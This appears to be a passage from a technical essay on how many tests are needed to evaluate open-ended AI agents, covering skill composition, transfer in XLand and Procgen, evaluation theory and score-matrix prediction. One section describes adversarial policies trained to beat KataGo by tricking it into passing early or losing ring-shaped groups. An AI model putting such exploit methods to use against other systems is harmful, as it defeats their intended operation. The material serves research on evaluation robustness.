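A harder version of the test left out 17 common skills and gave no credit when the answer named the skill it was meant to illustrate. GPT-4 then showed all the required skills half the time when asked for four, but only 12% of the time when asked for five. Its average success rate of 79% per skill, multiplied across five skills, predicts 31%. This suggests some extra difficulty at five skills, but the figures are imprecise because removing the common skills would have left only about 40 of the 100 combinations.

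Yu and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 must have produced combinations it hadn't seen in training. They estimated how often each skill and topic appears in a large public collection of text and how many sentences the collection contains. From this they calculated that the collection could contain at most about 7% of possible combinations of five uncommon skills and a topic. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of them, so over a third of its successes must have been new. For six skills the limit is 0.1% and GPT-4 scored 8%, so nearly all of those successes must have been new.

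The calculation assumes that skills appear in sentences independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. It also uses a public collection in place of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released. Because the topic is part of the combination, five familiar skills applied to an unfamiliar topic count as a new combination.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks were a poor guide to scores on Skill-Mix. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse at combining skills. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, which would have inflated their scores. But the results would also make sense if combining skills is a separate competency that varies between models and that the leaderboard hardly tests.

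### When testing the parts is enough

Opponents of the coverage argument can accept that skills combine in many ways. They can still argue that if an agent combines skills reliably, testers can check each skill and a few combinations, then infer the rest.

Evaluators can avoid testing most combinations of skills if results on small combinations predict results on larger ones. Suppose there are 100 skills, and an agent's success on a set of them depends only on its success with each skill and on how well each pair goes together. Then 100 numbers for the skills and 4,950 for the pairs determine the result for all 75 million sets of five. If triples matter as well, it takes 166,750 numbers. Software testers make a similar assumption when they test all combinations of a few settings at a time. The simplest form of this assumption would have failed for GPT-4 in 2023, because its success with pairs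 did not predict its success with sets of five.

The reply works only if the untested combinations are similar enough to the tested ones. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) points out that two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical skill and a logical one. A suite of easy pairings would then overstate how well a model combines skills. The paper's experiment tests whether models learn how to combine skills or learn only particular combinations. It trains models on texts that combine one, two or three skills, then tests them on combinations of up to five, including some made up entirely of skills left out of that training. If an agent could combine only the skills it had practised combining, testers would have little reason to skip any combination.

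The surroundings also have to stay the same, or the agent has to cope when they change. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this in language-model agents that type commands into a computer. They took tasks an agent had solved and changed one thing its solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The instructions and grading stayed the same, and the agents weren't told about the change. Averaged over seven models, the success rate on one attempt fell from 84% to 53% on the easiest of three sets of tasks and from 56% to 40% on the hardest.

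Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On the easiest set, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes (94.5% to 89.4%) but lower after them (61.9% to 74.2%). The order also reversed on the hardest set. Scores dropped as much as they did partly because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution, whereas a random change to a computer would usually be harmless. But this selection doesn't explain why some models' scores fell so much more than others'.

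The original tests may have left out one broad competency, the ability to notice that a plan has stopped working and find out why, rather than a separate competency for each changed environment. When Singh and colleagues trained agents on altered environments, the agents improved on altered tasks held out from that training, and the gains carried over to another benchmark. This would be surprising if every alteration needed its own skill. A suite could test the broad competency without listing every way a computer can change.

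### How far XLand's agents transferred

The XLand agent's performance on its generated test set doesn't show how it handles situations that the generator rarely or never produces. Stooke and colleagues wrote their 42 extra tasks partly to test this. The final agent averaged 585 points on them, which is at least 65% of the best possible average, since no agent can earn more than 900.

Some of the agent's behaviour was unplanned. In one task, it had to get close to a pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation that the training generator could not produce. It walked around looking for a way up, then began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget, walked up and reached the pyramid.

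In another task, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both the black and the yellow, with the black and yellow kept apart. It moved them around repeatedly, looking at the result each time, and stopped when it found a working arrangement after about 50 seconds. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it had to recognize success by sight.

Stooke and colleagues call these behaviours tool use and experimentation, but they are cautious about interpreting the throwing, which could have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. They chose these episodes because they were interesting, so the episodes show that the agent can sometimes do these things but not how often.

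The agent's failures suggest where transfer ended. In tasks with a chasm, the agent fell in and was trapped, probably because no training world had a pit without an exit. In another task, the co-player followed the agent anywhere, and the agent earned reward for leading it onto a certain floor. The agent never worked this out, but after 30 minutes of extra training on an easier version, it consistently led the co-player there.

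That extra training helped on every hand-written task where the team tried it. Average scores rose from 39% of the 900-point maximum to 77%, while new agents given the same 30 minutes reached only 9% and in most tasks learned nothing. (The paper reports an average improvement of 340%, which must come largely from tasks where the agent had started with very little, since the average score only doubled.)

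### AdA and human players

For AdA, the agent trained in XLand 2.0, transfer includes learning during the test. It attempts a task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. It remembers earlier trials, but its neural network's weights stay fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that with more trials it improved on over 80% of its 1,000 held-out tasks. A version trained for two players improved on almost 90% of its own held-out tasks.

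These 1,000 tasks resemble the training tasks. The comparison with people used 30 hand-written tasks. Both AdA and the human players improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is more informative than comparing the scores themselves.

The exceptions help in counting competencies. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, but AdA could not. This situation is extremely rare in AdA's training. AdA could solve a task called Small Workstation that people could not, probably because it demands very precise control. These opposite results are better evidence of two distinct competencies than if only one side had failed, because they can't be explained by one task simply being harder.

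AdA also transferred better when it trained on more tasks. The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. At the same network size, the larger pool gave higher test scores, especially on the tasks where the agent was weakest. Each task pairs a world with a game. The smaller pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The larger pool therefore has 125 times as many tasks but only about 12 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from new worlds and games and how much from new pairings.

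### Procgen and the number of levels behind one skill

An agent can also succeed at many tasks without the competency its success seems to show. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on levels drawn from the whole range of possible levels.

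Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, larger training sets eventually improved scores on the training levels too, which suggests that the agents had begun to learn something the levels have in common.

In a separate experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order, starting each episode at the first level and continuing until they failed. They became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the games in general.

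Counting tasks can overstate how many competencies agents acquire. In Procgen, agents trained on 10,000 levels instead of 100 gained one new competency, the ability to play the game. Much of an open-ended generator's output could likewise make existing skills more reliable, and a fixed suite of held-out levels would detect that improvement.

### Why good transfer helps and hurts a fixed suite

Scores are easier to trust when an agent transfers well. Once a Procgen agent does equally well on training levels and new ones, testers can estimate its average score across the whole range of levels from a few hundred of them. If an agent has memorized a sequence of levels, testers can't use even a perfect score on that sequence to predict how it will do on the next level.

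Transfer also gives agents abilities on tasks that nobody listed. The XLand agents got better at hide and seek although it was not among their training games, and Stooke and colleagues suspect that they learned the necessary behaviour in other games, such as those where one player had to see another. Testers would not have known from the training logs to look for it. The slab used as a ramp is a clearer case because it solved a problem outside the generator's range, so even a suite that sampled that range perfectly would not have included the problem.

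An agent that fails a test may pass after a little practice, such as the extra 30 minutes of training, so a suite that only tests agents without that practice will understate what users could get them to do. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents gained much less from their earlier training when they practised new tasks, so testers can't assume that all agents adapt equally quickly.

Some of what transfers may never affect a score. Stooke and colleagues made a game in which each player could move either of two equally convenient spheres, one of which the other player also wanted. The only reason to choose the uncontested sphere was to avoid a conflict. As training went on, the agent avoided conflict more often when playing against copies of itself, but its average reward in the game did not necessarily rise. The team noticed the change because they recorded which sphere the agent chose.

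## How few tests can tell a group of agents apart

Testers often want to know only which of several agents is best, for example to decide which one to keep training. For that purpose, a small suite can work as well as every test in the task space, however large the space is. De Jong and Pollack proved this for any fixed group of agents in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003). Their proof is probably the strongest formal argument for finite suites.

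### A bound that ignores the size of the task space

Suppose agents differ in some underlying objectives that nobody can observe directly, such as how well they navigate. Testers see only G(a, e), the outcome that agent a gets on test e. The theorem needs four definitions:

- Agent a dominates agent b if a is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Testers can also apply the word to test outcomes, by treating each test as an objective.
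- A test e makes a distinction in favour of a over b if G(a, e) > G(b, e).
- The interaction requirement links outcomes to objectives. It says that a is better than b on some objective if and only if a does better than b on some possible test.
- A complete evaluation set for a group of agents makes every distinction within the group that any possible test could make.

A group of n agents has n(n − 1) ordered pairs. A complete evaluation set needs only one test for each pair, which favours the first agent over the second, if such a test exists. The set therefore needs at most n(n − 1) tests, just under the n² that de Jong and Pollack give. That is 90 tests for 10 agents and 9,900 for 100. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible tests, so XLand's 11,746 test tasks would be enough for 108 agents if they were the right tasks.

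Telling a group of agents apart may take far fewer tests than there are agents, because one test can separate many pairs at once. Suppose that for any two of 100 agents, each can do something the other can't. Nine pass-fail tests could be enough to show this. There are 126 ways to choose four tests out of nine, and if each agent passes a different set of four, then each agent in any pair passes at least one test that the other fails.

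The theorem is that a dominates b on a complete evaluation set exactly when a dominates b on the underlying objectives. To prove one direction, suppose a dominates b on the tests but b is better on some objective. By the interaction requirement, b does better than a on some possible test. Because the set is complete, it must also contain a test on which b does better, which contradicts the assumption that a does at least as well on all of them. So b isn't better on any objective. And since a beats b on at least one test, the interaction requirement implies that a is better on some objective.

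Conversely, if a dominates b on the objectives, then a does better than b on at least one possible test and worse on none, so the complete set contains a test on which a does better.

De Jong and Pollack's own example has three agents and three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent 2 | fail | fail | pass |
| Agent 3 | pass | pass | fail |

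These tests make all but one of the six possible distinctions. Agent 1 passes no test that agent 3 fails, so agent 3 dominates agent 1. Agent 2 passes a test that both others fail, and each of them passes a test that agent 2 fails, so agent 2 has no dominance relation with either. Averaging the scores would put agent 3 first and the other two level, which would hide what only agent 2 can do. Leaving out test 3 would be worse, because agent 2 would then seem inferior to both others.

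Even in this small example, the three tests are complete only if no other possible test favours agent 1 over agent 3. If one exists, testers have to add it, and agent 3 no longer dominates.

The interaction requirement can also fail in practice, for instance when an agent exploits a loophole in the scoring.

### What a complete set leaves out

The guarantee covers only the agents in the group. Suppose a new agent, agent 4, gets the same results as agent 3 on all three tests but also passes a test that every other agent fails. The old tests can't distinguish agents 3 and 4. Each new agent adds two possible distinctions for every agent already in the group, so going from 100 agents to 101 takes at most 200 more tests. This growth is slow, and it depends on the number of agents rather than the number of tasks the generator could produce. But testers may have to search the whole task space to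 find the new tests. If the space has grown, a new task might also separate two old agents that no earlier task could.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the tests. De Jong and Pollack can guarantee a complete set only in the limit, by giving every possible test some chance of being generated and keeping any that makes a new distinction. Testers who follow this procedure can't tell when the set is complete.

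Their practical algorithm, DELPHI, evolves agents and tests together. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes all the parent's distinctions between agents and at least one more. They tried it on an artificial problem in which every agent and every test is a list of five numbers. To pass a test, an agent needs a number at least as large as the test's largest number, in the same position. The problem is hard because 86% of the random changes that raised one of an agent's numbers lowered another, usually by more. DELPHI kept raising all five numbers, while methods without the parent rule for tests ended up neglecting some of them. This is encouraging, but XLand's games are far more complicated than this problem.

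*Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, by Jaśkowski and Krawiec, proposes a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the test that makes the most distinctions between agents that the tests already selected do not make. The algorithm may keep more tests than necessary, and it can work only with the agents and tests sampled so far.

They also describe a version of Nim, with one pile of one stick and one pile of three, that is small enough to check completely. It has 144 strategies, but after merging those that always get the same results, six remain for the first player and nine for the second. If the first player's strategies are the agents and the second player's are the tests, four of the nine tests preserve every comparison among the six agents, although the general bound would allow 30. Three of those four lie on a single scale of increasing difficulty, so two dimensions describe the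 whole game. These dimensions resemble the latent factors that statisticians infer from correlated scores. Nim therefore supports the view that a few tests can represent many, but showing this required writing out the full table of results first.

The most important limit is that telling agents apart takes much less information than listing what each can do. A single agent has no other agent to be compared with, so the bound is 1 × 0 = 0 tests and an empty suite is complete. For two agents, the bound is two tests, even if the first has a thousand competencies that the second lacks.

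A complete set can also leave out any competency that all the agents have or all of them lack. If every agent in a group got stuck in chasms, as XLand's final agent did, a complete set for the group wouldn't need a task with a chasm. Adding an imaginary flawless agent to the group wouldn't help much, because one test that a real agent fails is enough to tell the two apart.

So a complete evaluation set can cover a tiny share of the agents' competencies. De Jong and Pollack's theorem doesn't rule out that this share shrinks as training goes on, but it shows that testers can compare agents correctly without covering most of what the agents can do.

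### Opponents as tests

In a competitive game, the tests are other players. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring an agent by its result against the possible opponent that is worst for it. Nobody can try every opponent, so testers estimate this result with a finite group. The estimate is good if the group includes an opponent that exploits the agent about as well as any could.

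How large the group must be depends partly on cycles, which are sets of strategies where each beats the one before it and the first beats the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰¹.

Each strategy in the construction has an identity number. The two players place stones on separate halves of the board, and the order in which each player fills its 180 points encodes its number. Both players then look up who should win in the same table, and the loser resigns. The 180 points can be filled in more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different orders, so that many strategies can each have their own number. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among them, including one enormous cycle.

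These Go strategies are weak, and no sensible player would use them. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies. They compare the games that people enjoy to a spinning top, in which height represents general strength and width represents how much strategies of similar strength cycle. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, very wide in the middle, and narrower again towards the best play, where differences in style matter less.

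In a simplified version of the model, strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in lower layers, so cycles can occur only within a layer. An agent that beats every member of a layer must belong to a higher one, so a complete layer of opponents makes a reliable test of progress. If the layers near the top are small, a modest population of strong opponents may be enough there. But Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to find out how many opponents are needed without working through the entire game tree.

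They looked for the shape in nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For the board games, they sampled about 1,000 players per game by running search programs at different strengths, including some that tried to lose. The results fitted the hypothesis. Among games designed for study, they found an exception in Blotto, where two players divide their tokens among several areas and try to win the most. Blotto players needed a growing mix of strategies as they got better. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used over a billion records of games between people and found the most cycling at middle ratings and less among the strongest players.

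These samples are large, but small compared with the number of possible strategies. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently. The sampled board-game programs and human chess players also weren't trained to exploit one particular opponent, so the studies could have missed cycles that only players trained that way would reveal.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

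In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained specialists of this kind against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Each adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could find out how the copy would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the copy's network weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked very well when KataGo played without searching ahead. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a second adversary.

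The second adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones arranged in a ring. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

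Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet they lose even to amateurs. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that cycles are rare among very strong players. In the layered model, all members of a cycle must share a layer, so one layer would have to range from amateurs to a superhuman program.

The spinning top hypothesis could still hold if KataGo isn't near the top. A perfect player would never lose to such an adversary, so cycles could disappear close to perfect play. But the hypothesis would then be much less useful to testers, who can't tell how close to perfect an agent is. KataGo could be far from the top even though it was well beyond the best human players by every ordinary measure.

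The case also shows how hard it can be to find a complete evaluation set. For a group of two players, KataGo and an amateur who can beat the adversary, a complete set needs at most two tests, and one of them must be an opponent that the amateur beats and KataGo doesn't. A suite of professionals and strong programs, however large, would probably have had no such opponent, and Wang and colleagues had to train one.

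Defences have so far had limited success. The rule against early passing stopped the first attack but left the second weakness in place, and KataGo agents trained specifically to resist the second attack still had the core vulnerability. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so an adversary that is hard to find may be useful in a fixed suite for years.

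### Weighting the tests that testers already have

Testers have to combine the results from a collection of opponents, and a single rating can't represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The first version won 70% of its games against the second, the second won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first. Elo ratings, the standard system in chess, predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

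Duplicate agents also distort average win rates. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, all three have the same average. Adding an exact copy of C gives B a second easy opponent and A a second hard one, so B's average rises to 66% and A's falls to 34%, even though no agent's skill has changed.

Nash averaging corrects for this. It sets the weights through a game in which two imaginary players each choose a mix of agents and score according to how their mixes do against each other. The weights come from a mix that no other mix beats on average. If several qualify, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Here A, B and C each get a third of the weight. When the copy of C is added, C and its copy get a sixth each, and every agent's score stays level. When agents are tested on tasks, one player chooses agents and the other looks for the tasks hardest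 for them.

But Nash averaging can't make up for a missing test. As Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge, the method is only as good as its data, and it ignores differences between tasks that don't affect the scores of the agents in the table. A table of Go results that left out the adversary would not reveal KataGo's weakness.

When a table contains only KataGo, the adversary that beats it, and an amateur who beats the adversary but loses to KataGo, Nash averaging gives all three the same score, whatever the exact win rates. The equal scores correctly reflect that each player can be beaten by another in the table, but they would be a poor basis for choosing a Go tutor.

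Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, raise three objections to Nash averaging. It needs scores that are comparable across tasks, it can discard most of the tasks, and its results can depend heavily on which agents are included. They propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, then applying a voting rule. This avoids putting all the scores on one scale and lets testers give important tasks more votes, but it discards information about how large the differences between agents were.

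Nash averaging also works only for two sides with directly opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends its protection against duplicates to any number of players and any pattern of interests. The method chooses the most stable joint plan of play from which no player gains by switching strategies. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it, which is never positive.

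Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models where anyone can submit prompts. Marris and colleagues suggest rating its models by treating it as a game with three players, two that choose models and one that chooses prompts. Submitting the same prompt a thousand times would then not help a favourite model. But the new rating still can't reveal a serious weakness if nobody has submitted a prompt that exposes it.

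### Whether better agents and better tests are one problem

Stooke and colleagues credit Garnelo and colleagues with the claim that finding better agents and improving evaluation "are the same problem", and XLand's normalised percentiles put that idea into practice. *Pick Your Battles*, the paper by Garnelo and colleagues, makes a more modest argument. It distinguishes the agent that is learning, the opponents it trains against and the opponents that evaluate it. All three roles benefit from a variety of strategies, and one population often fills more than one role. If an agent's true performance is its result against the opponent it does worst against, then evaluating it accurately means finding that opponent, which usually means training one.

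Garnelo and colleagues tested whether diverse evaluators give more accurate scores, using a modified rock-paper-scissors game for which they knew all the strategies needed for a correct evaluation. They trained 90 populations and had different groups of evaluators score them. A diverse group came closer to the correct scores than a less diverse one. In StarCraft II, the benefits of diversity for learners were less clear. Populations trained only by self-play had no measured diversity but won 44% of games against a set of test agents, while a more diverse population won 30%. Every population had at least one test agent it never beat, so the worst-case score was zero for all of them and the researchers used an average instead.

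The Go results support one half of the claim. Wang and colleagues improved the evaluation of KataGo by training another agent with much the same methods that had produced KataGo. That agent was a terrible Go player, so an agent that makes a better test need not be a better agent. Making KataGo stronger did not automatically provide the test either. After the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on a single graphics processor, mostly by playing against itself, KataGo still passed too early against an adversary that had trained for the equivalent of about 20 days.

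## Whether skills cluster enough for a few tests to suffice

Testers can rank a group of agents correctly without finding out most of what each one can do. Opponents of the coverage argument make the stronger claim that skills cluster, so an agent's results on a few tasks predict its results on the rest. Researchers can check this by collecting many agents' scores on many tasks, hiding some of the scores, and trying to predict them from the others. Most recent studies of this kind concern language models, but one from 2022 concerns reinforcement-learning agents that play Atari games.

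### How a few scores predict the others

A score matrix has a row for each agent and a column for each task. In this invented example, three agents have scores out of 100 on five tasks:

| | Maze | Recall | Search | Courier | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 48 |
| Agent B | 50 | 90 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| Agent C | 20 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 52 |

The last three columns are weighted averages of the first two. Search is half Maze and half Recall, Courier is 80% Maze and 20% Recall, and Sequence is 20% Maze and 80% Recall. A new agent, D, scores 70 on Maze and 30 on Recall. If the pattern holds, D will score 50 on Search, 62 on Courier and 38 on Sequence, so running those three tests is unnecessary.

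The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of hidden quantities per agent that can reproduce every score as a weighted sum. This matrix has rank 2, and one could call its two hidden quantities navigation and memory. Agent i's score on task j is

sᵢⱼ = uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂

where the u's are the agent's two abilities and the v's are the weights that the task gives them. Statisticians call such hidden quantities latent factors. If a matrix with 5,000 tasks had rank 2, two well-chosen tests would still be enough for a new agent, as long as earlier agents had taken all the tests and so revealed the weights. The tests don't have to isolate one factor each. D's scores on Search and Courier would also have been enough to work out the other three.

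Real scores contain noise and peculiarities of each task, so real score matrices are only approximately low-rank. Factor analysis estimates the factors from the correlations between columns. Matrix completion fits factors to the known scores and uses them to fill in the missing ones.

### Five Atari games in place of 57

The standard Atari benchmark has 57 games, and Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimate in *Atari-5* that reproducing one full run of a leading algorithm would cost between $31,000 and $110,000 in rented computing. To find a cheaper substitute, they gathered published results for 62 learning algorithms, tried every set of five games (about 3.8 million sets), and fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median score across all the games from its scores on the five. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, with a typical error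 of about 10%. The choice of games matters a lot, since Name This Game alone gave an error of 27%, while seven games used in an early paper on Atari agents gave 39%.

The 10% error is probably a little optimistic, because it comes from the best of 3.8 million sets, chosen using data from only 62 algorithms. When Aitchison and colleagues applied the formula to four algorithms from a paper that wasn't in their data, the error averaged 19%. They suspect that the other paper used different game settings, since the formula underestimated all four scores by a similar ratio and only one pair of algorithms changed places in the ranking.

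The median is also easier to predict than scores on individual games. It is the 29th of 57 scores, so an algorithm's scores on its 28 worst games could all fall to zero without changing it. The five games accounted for about 72% of the variance in scores across the full set, and a set of ten accounted for 80%. Predictions were poor for the "hard exploration" games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where many algorithms had done no better than random play.

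In this matrix, a row is usually a learning algorithm, not a single trained agent. For example, a separate Rainbow agent trained for ten days on each game. A correlation between Alien and Ms. Pac-Man therefore means that methods that learn one game well tend to learn the other well, not that an agent trained on Alien can play Ms. Pac-Man. The result helps researchers compare learning methods, but it is weaker evidence about a single agent that trains on a stream of generated tasks and must use the same network for all of them.

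### How many factors language models show

With language models, each row is one trained model that takes every test, which is closer to what testers of an open-ended agent would have. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) build complete matrices, in which every model has a score on every task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses scores from a public leaderboard. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, and more than three quarters of its matrix is empty.

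| Study | Language models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | One factor explains almost 70% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% of variance |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Two factors predict hidden scores best |

These counts differ partly because the studies used different counting methods. Krumdick and colleagues found two smaller factors beside the large one. Maimon and colleagues aimed to explain 85% of the variance, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the number of factors that predicted hidden scores with the least error. Their matrix has only about 31 scores per model, so estimating a third factor could add more error than it removes, even if the factor is real. Rank 2 therefore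 works well for prediction with their data, but it isn't a count of language models' abilities.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at small parts of their matrix with no missing scores, and two factors explained over 90% of the variance in each. This is weaker evidence than their result on hidden scores. One part had 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the top two factors would explain at least 40% of the variance even if the scores were random.

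Their larger factor looks like general capability, since all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The other separates long documents and coding from web search and competition mathematics. Maimon and colleagues' factors are harder to guess from what the tasks look like. Two tests of whether one sentence follows from another loaded on different factors, while a test of faithful summaries shared a factor with a test of symbolic arithmetic. A tester who picked one task from each apparent category could easily test one factor twice and miss another.

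### Predicting a new model from a few answers

Krumdick and colleagues predict scores from individual questions. They start from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form here, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is 3 units higher has a 95% chance. The first case tells testers over five times as much about the model's ability, because the result is less predictable. The researchers' best method gives each model a general ability plus a few others, and it picks each question in light of the model's earlier answers.

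In each trial, they fitted the method to 55 models and tested it on the other ten. After a new model answered 16 questions, the method predicted that model's scores on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted, with an average error of under 7 percentage points. When they chose questions that took little text to ask and answer, as well as being informative, the model had to read and write about 85% less text. However, the tasks are mostly short, with clear right answers, and the main analysis leaves out models built to reason at length.

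BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, works with whole benchmark scores. When they hid half of each model's scores, its median error on them was 4.6 points. For a more realistic test, they took 27 models, trained BenchPress only on models that had come out before each one, and revealed a few of the new model's scores:

| Scores revealed | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
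| 10 | 2.57 |

The last figure understates the method's error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. For a model with 25 known scores, ten of them revealed, the median error is the 13th smallest of the 25. Ten of the errors are zeros, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. When they hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress had about 15 scores per model to work from on average, and its median error on the hidden scores alone was still 4.6 points. The real error with ten scores is probably nearer to 5 points than to 2.6.

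BenchPress's scores are often accurate enough for choosing between models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Across all pairs, including near-ties, it was right 84% of the time. The case for sparse sampling is strong if testers only want a rough estimate of a new language model's performance on existing benchmarks.

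### A good average can hide a missing skill

Suppose the invented matrix grows to 50 tasks. Forty-nine combine navigation and memory, and testers can predict agent D's score on each with an error of 2 points. The fiftieth task is evading an opponent. Half of the earlier agents scored 90 on it and half scored 10, with no relation to their other scores, so the best guess for D is 50. D can't evade opponents and scores 10, which is 40 points below the guess.

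The error on that task is 40 points, but the average error across all 50 tasks rises only from 2 points to 2.8, and the median stays at 2. If every task contributes equally to the variance and the two factors fit the other 49 almost perfectly, the factors explain about 98% of the variance. A tester looking at these figures would think the suite worked very well, and might release an agent that any opponent can catch.

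If 10 of 100 tasks tested unrelated skills, the average error would rise to 5.8 points but the median would stay at 2. An average error of 6 or 7 points, like the one in Krumdick and colleagues' study, could therefore come from moderate errors on every task or large errors on a tenth of them. The study's errors were uneven, with reading comprehension and mathematics among the hardest tasks to predict.

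A factor can also explain most of the variance and still miss some skills. If each of 163 tasks contributes equally, the 30% of variance that one factor leaves unexplained equals the contribution of 49 tasks. Some of that 30% is noise and some belongs to smaller factors, but it could also include several skills like evasion. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, the unexplained variance is spread across the ten benchmarks. Each shares at least 58% of its variance with the general factor, so none measures an unrelated skill.

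They then looked for one outside those benchmarks, using tests adapted from neuropsychology. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. Models' overall results on the new tests correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks (0.86 across ten models), but their results on the image version of Raven's test hardly did (0.09). This matches the invented example, in which one skill varies separately from the rest of a collection that otherwise looks uniform. The evidence is thin, though, because with ten models at most, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

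Single ratings hide such differences. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal Chatbot Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, and found that their profiles across the eight factors differed substantially. The ratings were also only weakly related to the factors for precision and graduate-level reasoning, perhaps because people comparing two answers are more likely to reward fluency than to check figures.

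Aitchison and colleagues prove a limit that holds however strongly the tasks correlate. If two algorithms score the same on every game except one, and the subset leaves that game out, their subset scores must be equal even though one algorithm is better. At best, a subset score can avoid placing the better algorithm below the worse one. They recommend running the hard exploration games separately if those games matter to the researcher. This is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which skills the five games miss.

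### A competency that nobody tests has no column

Testers can use a score matrix to predict results on a task only if they have earlier agents' results on that task. Krumdick and colleagues' 112 tasks were new to the model under test, but the 55 other models had already answered every question in them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 316 benchmarks and kept 133, partly because they required each one to have scores from at least eight models. An unusual benchmark that only three developers had run would have been left out of the matrix, however important the skill it tested.

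Supporters of sparse testing can reply that adding a new task takes little testing. Maimon and colleagues estimate a new task's weights from the results of a few models, then predict the rest. They also checked what each of their 44 tasks added, and even the most distinctive ones sharpened the existing factors without creating new ones. So testers can often place a task among the known factors easily once someone has written it, but the coverage argument is about competencies that nobody thought to write a task for. A generator that keeps inventing tasks will also keep producing some that no agent has attempted yet.

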